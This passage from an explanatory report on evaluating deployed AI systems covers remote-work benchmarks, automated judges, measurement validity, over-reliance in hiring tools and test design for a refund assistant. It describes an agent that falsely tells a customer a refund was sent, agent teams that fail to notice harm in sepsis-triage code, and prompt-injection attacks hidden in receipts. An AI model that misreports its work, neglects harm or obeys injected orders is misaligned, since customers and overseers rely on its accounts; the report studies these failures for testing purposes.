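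The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% overstates how much the models improved. In the first round, the models had an hour for each project and little of the software that professionals use. By July 2026, the Center for AI Safety was giving them up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent to criticise drafts. It also allowed Fable 5 to spend $150 on a project, compared with $50 for other models. A company that deploys the same model with less time and fewer tools will probably get worse results.

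Neither test covers the refund assistant. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page lists customer service as excluded, because the index leaves out all projects that involve direct contact with clients. GDPval includes a task in which a government service representative answers one enquiry about a savings plan by email. That task is closer to the refund assistant's work, but the customer never replies to dispute the answer.

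### Automatic scoring and whole-work judgment

Both benchmarks rely on human experts, who are slow and expensive. Grading one comparison on GDPval took over an hour on average. The usual alternatives are a program that checks for specific results, a list of criteria called a *rubric*, or a language model that acts as the judge.

Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed rubrics but abandoned them because work could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards. Partial scores can also mislead. An answer about a refund might be polite, cite the right rule and give the right deadline but state the wrong amount, scoring three out of four while being useless to the customer. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) used a rubric to score models on their research group's regular work. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, fulfilled 65% of the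 rubric on average, but the share of tasks that a manager could accept without changes may be much lower.

Software has the same problem. Automatic tests check only the behaviour that someone thought to test, so code can pass them while being badly documented or hard for colleagues to maintain. This may be one reason why agents did worse when METR judged their work as a whole.

The Center for AI Safety measured how far an automated judge can be off. It built an agent that opened the AI's work and the professional's in real applications and decided whether a client would accept the AI's version. The researchers adjusted the judge until its acceptance rate on four older models matched the human figure of 3.3%. They then used it on two newer models:

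| Model | Human evaluators | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge overestimated GPT-5.5's success by a factor of 2.9 and Opus 4.8's by 2.3. One reason is that the judge was not good enough at using the software. For example, GPT-5.5 had delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom, made with an image generator, and a crude 3D model that looked nothing like it. A judge has to open and inspect the 3D model to notice the mismatch. The overestimates also suggest that checking a judge once is not enough, since this one was accurate on the AI models its designers had used to adjust it but wrong on the next generation.

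Human judgment also has weaknesses. Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators for the Remote Labor Index agreed 94.4% of the time on whether to accept a piece of work, but this is weak evidence of reliability because they rejected almost everything. Two people who each accepted 3% of projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time. Comparisons between two AIs' work, in which evaluators chose among three answers, provide better evidence. Evaluators agreed 56.9% of the time, against 33% by chance, and chose opposite winners in only 5.9% of cases.

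### What rankings can still show

The automated judge inflated the scores but put the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 is a perfect match). METR's time horizons were also more reliable for ranking models than as exact numbers, and this pattern is an important part of the case for benchmarks.

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has written a book on benchmarks, considers them fundamentally broken but fixable, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). Hardt calls them "the mistake that made machine learning" and has studied why they drove progress despite their flaws. The article gives two examples. In 1987, a US defence agency's benchmark for turning speech into text showed that the most advanced AI could not beat simple statistical methods, which contributed to a long decline in funding. In 2012,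 a neural network easily beat its rivals at classifying the images in a benchmark called ImageNet, and most of the field turned to that approach. The network's error rate on ImageNet would have been a poor forecast of its error rate on hospital scans, but the benchmark correctly showed which method was better, which was what researchers needed to know to decide what to work on.

A shop choosing between suppliers also needs to consider its mix of questions. A model that is more accurate than another in every category scores higher on any mix of them, but when each model is better at something, the order can depend on the mix. Say a rival model gets 90% of routine questions and 75% of disputes right. It scores 87% on the supplier's test, just behind the first model's 88%, but with the shop's customers it would score 79.5%, nine points ahead. The first model leads by 5 points on routine questions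 and trails by 15 on disputes, so the two are level when routine questions make up 75% of the total. Below that share the rival is the better choice. To decide, the shop only needs to know whether its own share is above or below 75%.

### From one agent to a team

Developers increasingly build systems from several agents. The shop might have one agent that talks to the customer, one that checks the rules and one that sends the money, all running on the same model. Test results for that model on its own may not hold for the group. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on two programming tasks and ten consulting proposals, using five of Anthropic's Claude models.

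In one of the programming tasks, the agents had to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each team had a manager, who divided up the work, and eight programmers. The agents' instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 people, which would bring the average cost across all 100 patients to at least $1,445. The agents could not meet both goals and had to decide which mattered more.

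Software written by teams of agents running on Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had a detection rate 59 percentage points lower than software written by one agent working alone. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On the other programming task, a news recommender that had to balance readership against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models lost between 12 and 17. An operator could not have predicted these results from the single-agent scores or from how a team did on the other task.

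Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to *diffusion of responsibility*. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished software on real data, and less likely to notice that it would harm patients. When they did notice, they were less likely to fix the problem, often because it lay outside the part they had been given. On the sepsis task, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average across the models. The difference shrank to 4 points once the analysis accounted for whether anyone in a run had tested the software, noticed harm and tried to fix it. This is a statistical association, and the language model that labelled the agents' behaviour was given the outcome of each run, which may have influenced the labels. The explanation fitted the news recommender less well, consistently accounting for part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

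Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most effective change was having the manager write a safety specification and making one programmer responsible for the whole system's safety, with permission to change anyone's files. This brought sepsis detection back to about the level of a single agent and closed most of the gap on the recommender for every model except Opus 4.6. All the teams used Claude models, and the programming tasks had goals that could not all be met at once, so the gaps could be smaller in ordinary work. A refund assistant still faces a milder version of the same conflict, between refunding customers what they are owed and saving the shop money. If the shop splits the assistant into several agents, it should test them together on cases where those two aims conflict.

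## How do evaluators decide what to measure in a given setting?

Before the shop can test its assistant on cases where the customer and the shop want different things, someone has to decide what a good answer would be. The managers might say that the assistant should treat customers fairly. That could mean giving the same decision to everyone with the same facts, or paying whatever the law requires, even to customers who don't know their rights. An assistant that wrongly refuses every customer would meet the first definition but not the second. Social scientists have the same trouble with concepts like "democracy" and "ideology", and they have a procedure for measuring such concepts numerically.

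### From a broad concept to a number

In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) apply this procedure to generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content. They adapted their four-level framework from the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier. The *background concept* is everything that people might mean by a word. The *systematized concept* is one explicit definition, which spells out what to look for. The *instrument* is whatever produces the numbers, such as guidelines for human raters or a scoring program, and the *measurements* are the numbers themselves. Evaluators often call a property defined this way a *construct*.

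Their main example is text that demeans social groups. The background concept covers every group and every sense of "demeaning", so the evaluators first choose some groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. They then look in sociolinguistics and social psychology for recognisable patterns, such as comparing a group to an animal or a disease. Each pattern gets an *indicator*, here a count of how often it occurs in one output, and the output's score is the sum of the counts:

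score = n₁ + n₂ + … + nₖ

The evaluators build the instrument only at this stage. They choose raters, write guidelines with examples and counterexamples, and run pilot studies to find out where raters disagree. Adding the terms in the formula is also a decision, because it treats one comparison to a disease as exactly as bad as one comparison to an animal.

If the definition is kept separate from the instrument, people can argue about the definition without knowing how a scoring program works. A disabled reader might point out that the list leaves out the familiar pattern of calling disabled people "inspirational". A technical check of the program wouldn't reveal that gap, because the program would be working as designed.

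Developers of AI tests often build a test for a concept without first defining the concept precisely. Wallach and colleagues cite StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping that give only a general definition of a stereotype. Crowdworkers therefore had to decide for themselves, for instance, whether a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype. If they disagreed, the score mixes two different properties.

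The last step is to check whether the results mean what the evaluators claim. Suppose the shop defines fair treatment as giving the same decision to customers with the same facts, however well they write English. It writes 200 pairs of messages, one fluent and one in broken English, and counts the pairs that get different decisions. Wallach and colleagues list seven kinds of check, which the shop could apply like this:

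| Check | What the shop would ask |
|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the pairs look reasonable to staff who deal with customers? |
| Content validity | Does the definition leave out something important, such as longer waits for some customers? |
| Convergent validity | Do the results agree with another sound measure of the same thing, such as an expert review of real chats? |
| Discriminant validity | Do they differ from measures of other things, such as overall accuracy? |
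| Hypothesis validity | Do they fit what the shop already knows, for instance that garbled order dates cause mistakes? |
| Predictive validity | Do they predict something outside the test, such as complaints? |
| Consequential validity | What will happen once managers start chasing this number? |

The last check matters because the shop could get a perfect score by refusing both customers in every pair. There is no definite answer to how much validity is enough, but Wallach and colleagues want stronger evidence where the stakes are higher, and a new check whenever evaluators use an instrument in a new setting.

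### Context specification

This framework helps once evaluators have a concept, but they first need to find out which concepts matter in a particular workplace. Holmes and colleagues do this with a method they call *context specification*, which turns the scattered concerns of people around a system into named constructs before anyone picks a metric.

Evaluators start with facts about the setting: who is involved, what the system is for, how the work gets done, which rules apply, and what documents and logs exist. They then interview people, run workshops or surveys, group the concerns they hear, and write a definition for each. A language model can read the policies and logs and suggest topics. But workarounds, incentives and time pressure rarely appear in documents, so evaluators usually have to ask about those in person.

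The main output is a *context brief*. It describes the people, the workflow and the decisions ahead, and maps each concern to a construct and then to candidate indicators. It also sets out *linking mechanisms*, plausible routes from something the system does to an outcome people care about. For each open question, the team notes whether a computer test can answer it (*in silico*) or someone has to observe the system in use (*in situ*). The people who design the evaluation then choose the final metrics.

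### The rail operator

Holmes and colleagues illustrate the method with a hypothetical case, which doesn't show that the method works. A publicly owned rail operator with 1,000 employees is hiring Rail Operations Controllers across 20 regions. The jobs are safety-critical, and the operator has many applications and little time. It is considering a supplier's tool that ranks candidates before interview and includes a chatbot that answers questions from human resources (HR) staff about the candidates. The supplier advertises the tool as fast and consistent.

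HR staff have noticed that the tool might change the risks in shortlisting, and senior leaders commission an evaluation. The team maps the hiring process and sketches where the tool's outputs would go. The team uses a language model to search for policies and past decisions, and interviews HR staff, hiring managers and senior leaders. Some HR staff also try a mock-up, so the team can see how they use the scores and chatbot answers under realistic conditions.

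Four concerns emerge. The concerns and constructs below are from Holmes and colleagues, and the indicators are examples of what could follow from them.

| Concern | Construct | Possible indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Does the tool save staff time or create rework? | Productivity | Staff hours per suitable candidate, including corrections |
| Are employees relying on it too much and losing critical skills? | Over-reliance | How often screeners drop a sound judgement after seeing a wrong ranking |
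| Does it shift liability to frontline workers? | Accountability | Who had to answer for past shortlisting mistakes |
| Who consistently benefits, and who takes on new risks? | Fairness and equity | Shortlisting rates for equally qualified candidates from different groups |

According to the sample brief, HR staff can accept a ranking, override it or escalate it. They use the chatbot for borderline or surprising candidates and during hiring meetings, and they are getting into the habit of trusting the top-ranked names. The brief lists three linking mechanisms: staff under time pressure may lean on the ranking, the chatbot's summary may fix their view of a candidate, and the tool's criteria may not match the skills needed to manage disruption on the railway. The team doesn't yet know how often staff override the ranking or in which direction, whether anyone records the overrides, or whether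 staff read the summary before the application. It also doesn't know how far the shortlisted candidates' skills differ from industry norms.

### Making over-reliance observable

To measure whether screeners rely too much on the tool, the operator has to know when the tool was wrong and what the screener thought before seeing its output. How often screeners agree with the tool is not enough, because a screener who agrees 95% of the time may be using an excellent tool or may have stopped reading applications.

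Say two screeners each receive 20 wrong recommendations, and each ends up following 18 of them.

| What happened | Screener A | Screener B |
|---|---|---|
| Made the same mistake before seeing the advice, and kept to it | 12 | 16 |
| Was right at first, then followed the advice | 6 | 2 |
| Was right at first, and stayed right | 2 | 2 |

Researchers would count these cases in different ways. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice. Ten used a traditional definition, which counts any acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance, so both screeners score 90%. Another ten looked at whether people changed their minds. On that basis, A gave up a correct judgement in six cases out of eight (75%) and B in two out of four (50%). The remaining two counted even a switch from a wrong answer to a right one as over-reliance,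 of a beneficial kind.

For the railway, changes of mind are probably the better measure. As *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains, when a person and an AI agree from the start, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI. Screener A has to learn to resist bad advice, while screener B mostly needs to know more about the controller's job.

The construct is therefore a screener changing a correct judgement of an application to match a wrong ranking. Measuring this requires two things that the normal workflow doesn't supply. The first is the screener's opinion before the ranking appears, which 20 of the 22 experiments collected. The second is a right answer, which experienced controllers could provide for a sample of applications by judging them without seeing the ranking. Later job performance would help too, but the railway would have it only for the people it hired.

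### What logs show and what they miss

The tool's log could record each ranking, the time a screener spent on each application, and every override. That would be enough for an evaluator to spot a screener who accepts 50 rankings in ten minutes.

Real recruitment logs limit what evaluators can learn. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 recruitment tasks at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal and Kaya's employer. The logs recorded whether recruiters consulted the AI's recommendations, which CVs they viewed and clicked on, and which candidates they contacted. Jobindex did not know who got the jobs. Recruiters also chose when to consult the AI, often based on how difficult a vacancy looked, so any difference in results between tasks with and without the AI could come from the vacancies.

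Kaya and Bogers had to choose a definition of fairness as well, and they based it on their earlier interviews with job seekers, recruiters and companies. The choice can reverse a finding. Imagine that 100 men and 100 women apply to the railway, that 40 of the men and 20 of the women are qualified, and that the tool shortlists 20 qualified men and 10 qualified women:

All applicants: (10/100) ÷ (20/100) = 0.5

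Qualified applicants: (10/20) ÷ (20/40) = 1

Women do half as well as men by the first ratio, far below the 0.8 that US guidelines treat as a rough minimum. The tool treats the sexes equally by the second ratio, which is closer to the measure Kaya and Bogers used. The second ratio depends on who decided what "qualified" means, and AI may heavily influence that decision. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 American recruiters, who generally believed that they had the final say. Yet generative AI was helping to define job requirements, write interview rubrics and summarise conversations with candidates. The sample is too small to show how common this is. A log of accepted and rejected rankings would not show any of this influence, but an observer sitting with the staff could see it.

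Evaluators also can't tell from logs why people leave a ranking alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when corrections took extra effort. If the railway's tool requires people to type a reason for every override, the override rate may be low mostly because they don't want to type one.

The railway could test whether the ranking influences its screeners by having them work through some old applications with it and others without it. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison by having 528 people choose candidates for interview from résumés of similar quality, both with and without simulated AI advice. Without advice, they picked white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the advice favoured one group, they favoured the same group up to 90%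 of the time. In some conditions the advice swayed even people who thought it was poor, so asking screeners whether they trust the tool would not reliably show whether it influences them.

### Activity and results

Even a clearly defined measure can mislead if it captures only activity when the organisation cares about results. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same calendar week one year earlier. The table shows the estimates for developers who adopted all three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

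| Outcome | Level compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%, but the two figures cover slightly different tools. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, an article for MIT Sloan, that the researchers did not estimate an effect on releases for agents that work alone, because these agents cannot release software directly. With the other two kinds of tool, commits rose by 140%. That is probably the fairer figure to compare with the rise in releases, and the gap is still very large.

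Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps rose overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by downloads or ratings, did not rise in any of the four.

Their explanation is that people still have to review, test and launch what the AI helps to write. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next. This number describes how easily one can replace the other, and at zero they would be useful only in fixed proportions. For a single stage, with equal weights for simplicity, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

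Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where X is the work arriving from the earlier stage, H is human effort and Y is what comes out. With X and H both at 1, Y is 1. If AI raises X to 2.8 and people work no harder, Y rises only to 1.24. With unlimited X it would still stop at 1.26.

The study covers little of the software that companies write for their own use, and it measures quality only indirectly, through downloads and ratings. New apps may also need longer than three months to find users. Still, a manager who counted commits would think the tools had nearly tripled output, while one who counted users of new apps would see no gain.

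For the railway, the equivalent of counting commits is counting applications screened per hour. The railway needs controllers who cope when a signal fails at rush hour, but it may not find out for a year whether it has hired them. It will have to use an earlier measure as a stand-in, or *proxy*, and later check whether the proxy predicted good controllers. Waters warns in *Measuring with Proxies and Scenarios in AI Evaluation* that without this check, an organisation can end up optimising for the wrong outcome. The shop has the same problem if it counts chats that end without a member of staff stepping in, because that count includes customers who gave up in frustration.

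### Time, power and comparability

Interviews and workshops take much longer than running a benchmark. Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Reality Check*, acknowledge that contextual work has a reputation for being slow and expensive, and Schwartz and colleagues concede in *CIRCLE* that it is. They argue that it produces more valid evidence, which bears directly on whether to deploy a system. That is plausible, but *CIRCLE* illustrates the process with an imagined classroom and does not compare decisions made with and without it. Wallach and colleagues say evaluators can use the four levels without consulting anyone, but advise against this when the stakes are high.

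Automation could save some of the time spent defining concepts, and *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (2026) tests whether AI can make it more practical to define them properly. *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026), which is about economics, argues that AI already makes candidate measures easy to produce, and that the limiting factor is knowing enough to say precisely what one is measuring. A language model could offer the railway 30 definitions of over-reliance in a minute, but someone who knows the work would still have to choose one. A good definition will probably remain useful through several changes of supplier, whereas test questions can become too easy when a better model arrives.

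The influence of powerful people is harder to deal with. Holmes and colleagues want the process to include people who stand to lose from the choice of criteria, but they admit that office politics can limit what a team hears and records. Even their own example, which names job candidates as an affected group, leaves them out. The team interviews only HR staff, hiring managers and senior leaders, and the sample brief doesn't list candidates as stakeholders.

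Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses an algorithm to help screen reports of child abuse and neglect. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) describes a four-year process that included an ethical review and outside evaluations. The external stakeholders named in one evaluation included caseworkers, advocacy groups and a judge, but not the families who had been reported. A 2024 evaluation measured accuracy and racial disparities, but neither measure could show whether treating poverty as a sign of risk was itself harmful. The process had also filtered out objections to the system's premise before consultation began.

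Wallach and colleagues reply that an explicit definition gives outsiders something they can dispute. This helps only if outsiders can also change the definition. *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026) describes a prototype that let people without AI training build their own fairness measures and apply them immediately. Control over scoring also matters. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reports that Kenya contributed tasks on fraud and phishing to a joint international test of AI agents but did not set the scoring. The paper proposes that every participant should lead at least one area, including its metrics.

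Local definitions also make results hard to compare. Schwartz and colleagues propose sharing constructs between sites, and Holmes and colleagues hope that the research forum they belong to will help build libraries of them, with scoring rubrics. Sites would need to share definitions as well as names, since researchers on AI advice all write about over-reliance but count it in three different ways. Even with a shared definition, different settings may need different indicators. In *CIRCLE*'s classroom, a sign of over-reliance is a teacher who seldom checks AI-written quizzes against what pupils are supposed to learn. If teachers at a school leave 30% of quizzes unchecked and people at the railway abandon 30% of their correct judgements, the two places don't necessarily have equally serious problems. Two railways that used the same definition, the same kind of expert panel and similar applications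 could compare their figures directly.

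## How is a test of a deployed system built, scored and given a pass mark?

Once the shop has defined what it wants from the assistant, it has to turn those definitions into test conversations, run them and decide whether the results justify a launch. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), sets out voluntary guidelines for doing this with applications based on large language models (LLMs). The July 2026 guidance from Singapore AISI, part of a series by an international network of AI institutes, adapts the kit and adds advice on agents.

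Both follow roughly the same sequence: choose the risks, reproduce the live system, build test cases, choose graders, analyse the failures and compare the results with a pass mark. IMDA wants a first version of the pass mark set before testing starts, so that nobody can change it after seeing the scores.

### Choosing the risks

IMDA lists five common risks. The examples here apply them to the refund assistant.

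| Risk | What could go wrong | What to test it with |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination and inaccuracy | The assistant promises 30 days when the rule is 14 | Questions with known answers in the rules file |
| Bias in decisions | It refuses more claims in broken English | Pairs of messages that differ only in language |
| Undesirable content | It insults an angry customer | Abusive and provocative messages |
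| Data leakage | It reveals another customer's address | Requests about other people's orders |
| Adversarial prompts | It obeys an order to ignore the refund rules | Known attacks, in messages and hidden in attached receipts |

The version that sends money needs a longer list. Singapore AISI adds wrong or unauthorised actions, systems that gain more access than they should have, and tools that stop working or return garbled results.

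Few organisations can test everything equally thoroughly, so IMDA suggests ranking risks by severity and likelihood. A risk is more severe when the system is public-facing or connects to other systems, and more likely when the system acts without a person's approval or produces more output than anyone can review. Giving the assistant access to payments therefore raises both the severity and the likelihood of wrong answers.

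A team can start from a long official list and cut it down, or start from what worries the deployer and the people affected. IMDA considers the second route faster but warns that the team may have to justify its choices later. One of the kit's examples is CREX, a startup whose platform estimates hotels' carbon emissions from their bills and invoices. CREX worried mainly about wrong figures, but it also saw that someone might try to manipulate the platform into reporting zero emissions. The shop has the same problem, because some of its users gain when the assistant makes a mistake.

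### Reproducing the live system

A test should run on a copy of the system that customers will use, with the same instructions, filters, tools and data. Singapore AISI also includes the system's memory, since earlier conversations can change its behaviour. For example, if an assistant can remember that a customer complained yesterday, a test that always starts with a blank history won't show how that memory affects its replies.

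The copy also has to be a *sandbox*, an environment cut off from live systems, so that test refunds don't move real money and test emails don't reach real customers. The shop can replace the bank with a stand-in program that accepts the same requests and gives the same kinds of reply.

The stand-in also needs to copy the bank's faults. For example, a payment request may time out after the bank has already sent the money. An assistant that tries again without checking the payment record will pay twice, but the test won't reveal this mistake if the stand-in instantly confirms every payment.

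### The route of access

Evaluators also need to access the system the way its users do. Tests of chatbots on questions about American elections show why. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reported on a study of seven AI services before the November midterms. The firm Dewey Digital ran the study for Gardner's organisation, Innovating for the Public Good, and had collected 151,872 answers by late October.

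In an October sample of questions about how to vote, 13.9% of the answers contained an outdated or inaccurate statement. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

Each of these brand names covers several systems. The public can use a chatbot on a website, while programmers can connect to the underlying model through a developer interface (an API). The website may add instructions, web search and filters, so the same question can get a different answer there than through the API. Gardner's release does not state which route the testers used for each service, and readers would need to know that before applying the one-in-three figure to people who use Claude's website.

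In a 2024 Las Vegas Sun article, testers described how about 50 election officials, researchers and other experts had tried five models on voters' questions. They used developer interfaces, which they acknowledged don't always give the same answers as the chatbots' websites.

A developer interface is still convenient, because a program can send thousands of questions through it overnight. The shop could run its full test that way and then enter 100 of the same questions in the chat window on its website. If the two sets of answers often differ in substance, the overnight test did not measure the system that customers use.

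### Building the test cases

Singapore AISI recommends listing all the categories and variations before choosing cases from each. The shop might combine five topics (routine returns, missing parcels, faulty goods, gifts and questions unrelated to refunds) with four kinds of customer (fluent, writing in a second language, angry and dishonest). Ten cases for each of the 20 combinations would make 200. The shop can then add cases where mistakes are expensive, and reweight the results to match the mix of conversations it actually has.

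The unrelated questions test whether the assistant stays within its job. In IMDA's illustration, a shop's chatbot explains the refund policy for a television but declines to discuss whether parents are responsible for their children's crimes. A system can also decline too much, which a test that counts only false statements would miss. In Gardner's study, 32% of the Spanish voting questions got a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

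The test questions should also be worded realistically. Dewey Digital took its questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions and kept the exact phrasing. This is better than inventing tidy questions, though people may write differently to a chatbot than to a search engine. The shop would do better to use its old customer emails, after removing the personal details.

If there are too few emails of some kind, a language model can write variations on the existing ones. Singapore AISI advises checking these synthetic cases with experts and against real logs. A model asked to write as a confused customer may still give the order number, the date and the reason for the return in a single clear message.

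Fixed questions also work badly for disputes, which usually take several messages, because each customer message depends on the assistant's last reply. A person or a program therefore has to play the customer. Real customers can still act in ways the testers didn't expect, which is one reason to run tests with users.

### Choosing graders

With the conversations collected, something has to decide which ones failed.

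| Grader | Works well for | Main weaknesses | Use in the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules in a program | Facts with one right answer | Marks down correct answers in different words | Comparing the amount paid with the amount owed |
| A person who knows the work | Judgment and unusual cases | Slow and expensive | Deciding whether a disputed claim was handled properly |
| A language model as judge | Free text in large quantities | Inconsistent between runs, may favour long answers or share the tested system's faults | Flagging answers that contradict the rules file |

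Singapore AISI considers human grading the most reliable but recommends combining methods, because people can't read everything.

Long answers are easier to grade in pieces. IMDA suggests splitting them into separate claims and computing two scores:

precision = accurate claims in the answer ÷ all claims in the answer

completeness = accurate claims in the answer ÷ all claims in the expected answer

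In IMDA's example, an answer about returning wireless headphones makes five claims: a refund is possible, the customer must return the headphones within 14 days, the customer pays for shipping, the refund is for the full amount, and it takes five to seven business days. If the assistant leaves out the shipping cost and gets the rest right, its precision is 4/4 (100%) and its completeness is 4/5 (80%).

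The shop should probably treat any missing cost or deadline as a failure, because a customer who has never heard of the shipping charge has no reason to ask about it. IMDA says a question-answering system may reasonably put precision first, since users can ask for whatever is missing, but that reasoning is doubtful here.

The definition of a failure can change the result as much as the choice of grader. In Gardner's sample, 13.9% of the voting answers stated a fact that was wrong or out of date, but only 5.9% could have misled a voter into, for example, missing a deadline or skipping a required step. The shop needs to measure both the share of answers with a factual error and the share that could mislead someone in this way.

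### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

Suppose an automated grader flags 80 of 1,000 test conversations as failures, but some of those flags are wrong and it misses other failures. The true failure rate could be higher or lower than 8%.

To correct for this, the shop needs to know the grader's *sensitivity*, the share of real failures that it flags, and its *specificity*, the share of good conversations that it passes. Experienced staff can measure both by grading a sample themselves. If p is the true failure rate, then

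flagged share = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives

p = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, this becomes

p = (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 3.5%

The true failure rate is less than half the observed one. In 1,000 conversations there are about 35 real failures, and the grader catches 32 of them. It also flags 48 of the 965 good conversations, so 48 of its 80 flags are false alarms. Even quite accurate graders produce mostly false alarms when failures are rare.

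The correction depends on the accuracy of the estimates that go into it. If the grader passed 190 of 200 conversations that staff had judged good, its estimated specificity is 95%, with a margin of error of about three points. The formula gives a true failure rate of zero if the specificity is 92%, and nearly 7% if it is 98%. A shop with a 5% limit on failures could not tell whether the assistant had passed.

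The shop can get a better estimate by having staff read all 80 flagged conversations. They would discard the 48 false alarms and keep the 32 real failures, and dividing 32 by the sensitivity of 0.9 again gives about 35, or 3.5%. The specificity no longer affects the estimate, and an error in the sensitivity has less effect. If the sensitivity were really 80%, the estimate would rise only to 4%.

A grader's accuracy can also change when the system being tested changes, as happened with the Center for AI Safety's automated judge. The shop should therefore recheck its grader whenever the supplier replaces the model.

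### Scoring an agent's outcome and its steps

For the version that pays refunds, the shop can check what the assistant did as well as what it wrote. For example, a customer might be owed £60 in each of four test runs.

| Run | Checked the order | Paid £60 | Gave the customer a true account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No, the payment service was down | Yes, and passed the case to staff |
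| 4 | Yes | No, the payment service was down | No, said the money was on its way |

If the score depends only on the payment, runs 1 and 2 pass and runs 3 and 4 fail. But in run 2 the assistant paid without checking anything, and was right only because this customer happened to be honest. Run 3 is about as good as the circumstances allowed. Run 4 could leave a customer waiting for money that will never arrive.

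Singapore AISI therefore recommends measuring the steps as well as the outcome, and comparing what an agent claims to have done with what it did. The shop can make this comparison with a simple program that reads the payment record.

A test that scores steps against one exact sequence of actions will fail an agent that reaches the right result by another sensible path. Singapore AISI thinks exact sequences suit agents with a fixed workflow, while tests of more open-ended agents need milestones and a check on the final state of the records. A refund assistant, for example, must confirm the order before it pays, but the test shouldn't penalise it for reading either the order or the refund rules first.

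### Finding out why the system failed

The shop can't work out what to repair from an overall failure rate. Singapore AISI recommends breaking the results down by category and then reading the logs and transcripts of the failures. In the refund test, the shop might find that most failures involve sale items, and that the assistant kept finding an old version of the rules.

Results from small categories can be misleading, though. If the true failure rate is 3.5% everywhere and the shop has 20 categories of ten cases each, there is about a 60% chance that at least one category will have two or more failures, an apparent rate of 20% or higher. The shop should run new cases in the suspicious category before rewriting anything.

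IMDA also recommends testing the parts of a system. Evaluators can test one part alone, or switch it off and see how the whole system's results change. In the example of sale items, they would send questions to the search function and check which documents it returns. This is useful even when the answers look right. IMDA points out that a system can give a correct answer after retrieving irrelevant documents, perhaps because the model had learned a typical rule in training. The system would then give the same answer even after the shop changed its policy.

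### How many clean results are enough?

Suppose the shop runs 300 conversations and finds no failures at all. If the true failure rate is p and the conversations are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

The shop can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. At that rate, a service used 10,000 times a day could still fail 100 times a day. For any test with no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials.

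| Independent trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures still possible in 10,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 580 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 150 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

IMDA recommends at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a broader one, though it says no single number is right for every test. Samples of that size can reveal common problems, but even a fairly frequent problem can still be missed.

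The kit's example underestimates how many prompts are needed to detect rare failures. It says that detecting a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence takes roughly 10,000 prompts for each type of risk. At that failure rate, there would be a 37% chance of seeing no failures in 10,000 prompts. The test would need about 92,000, which strengthens IMDA's conclusion that brute-force testing may be impractical.

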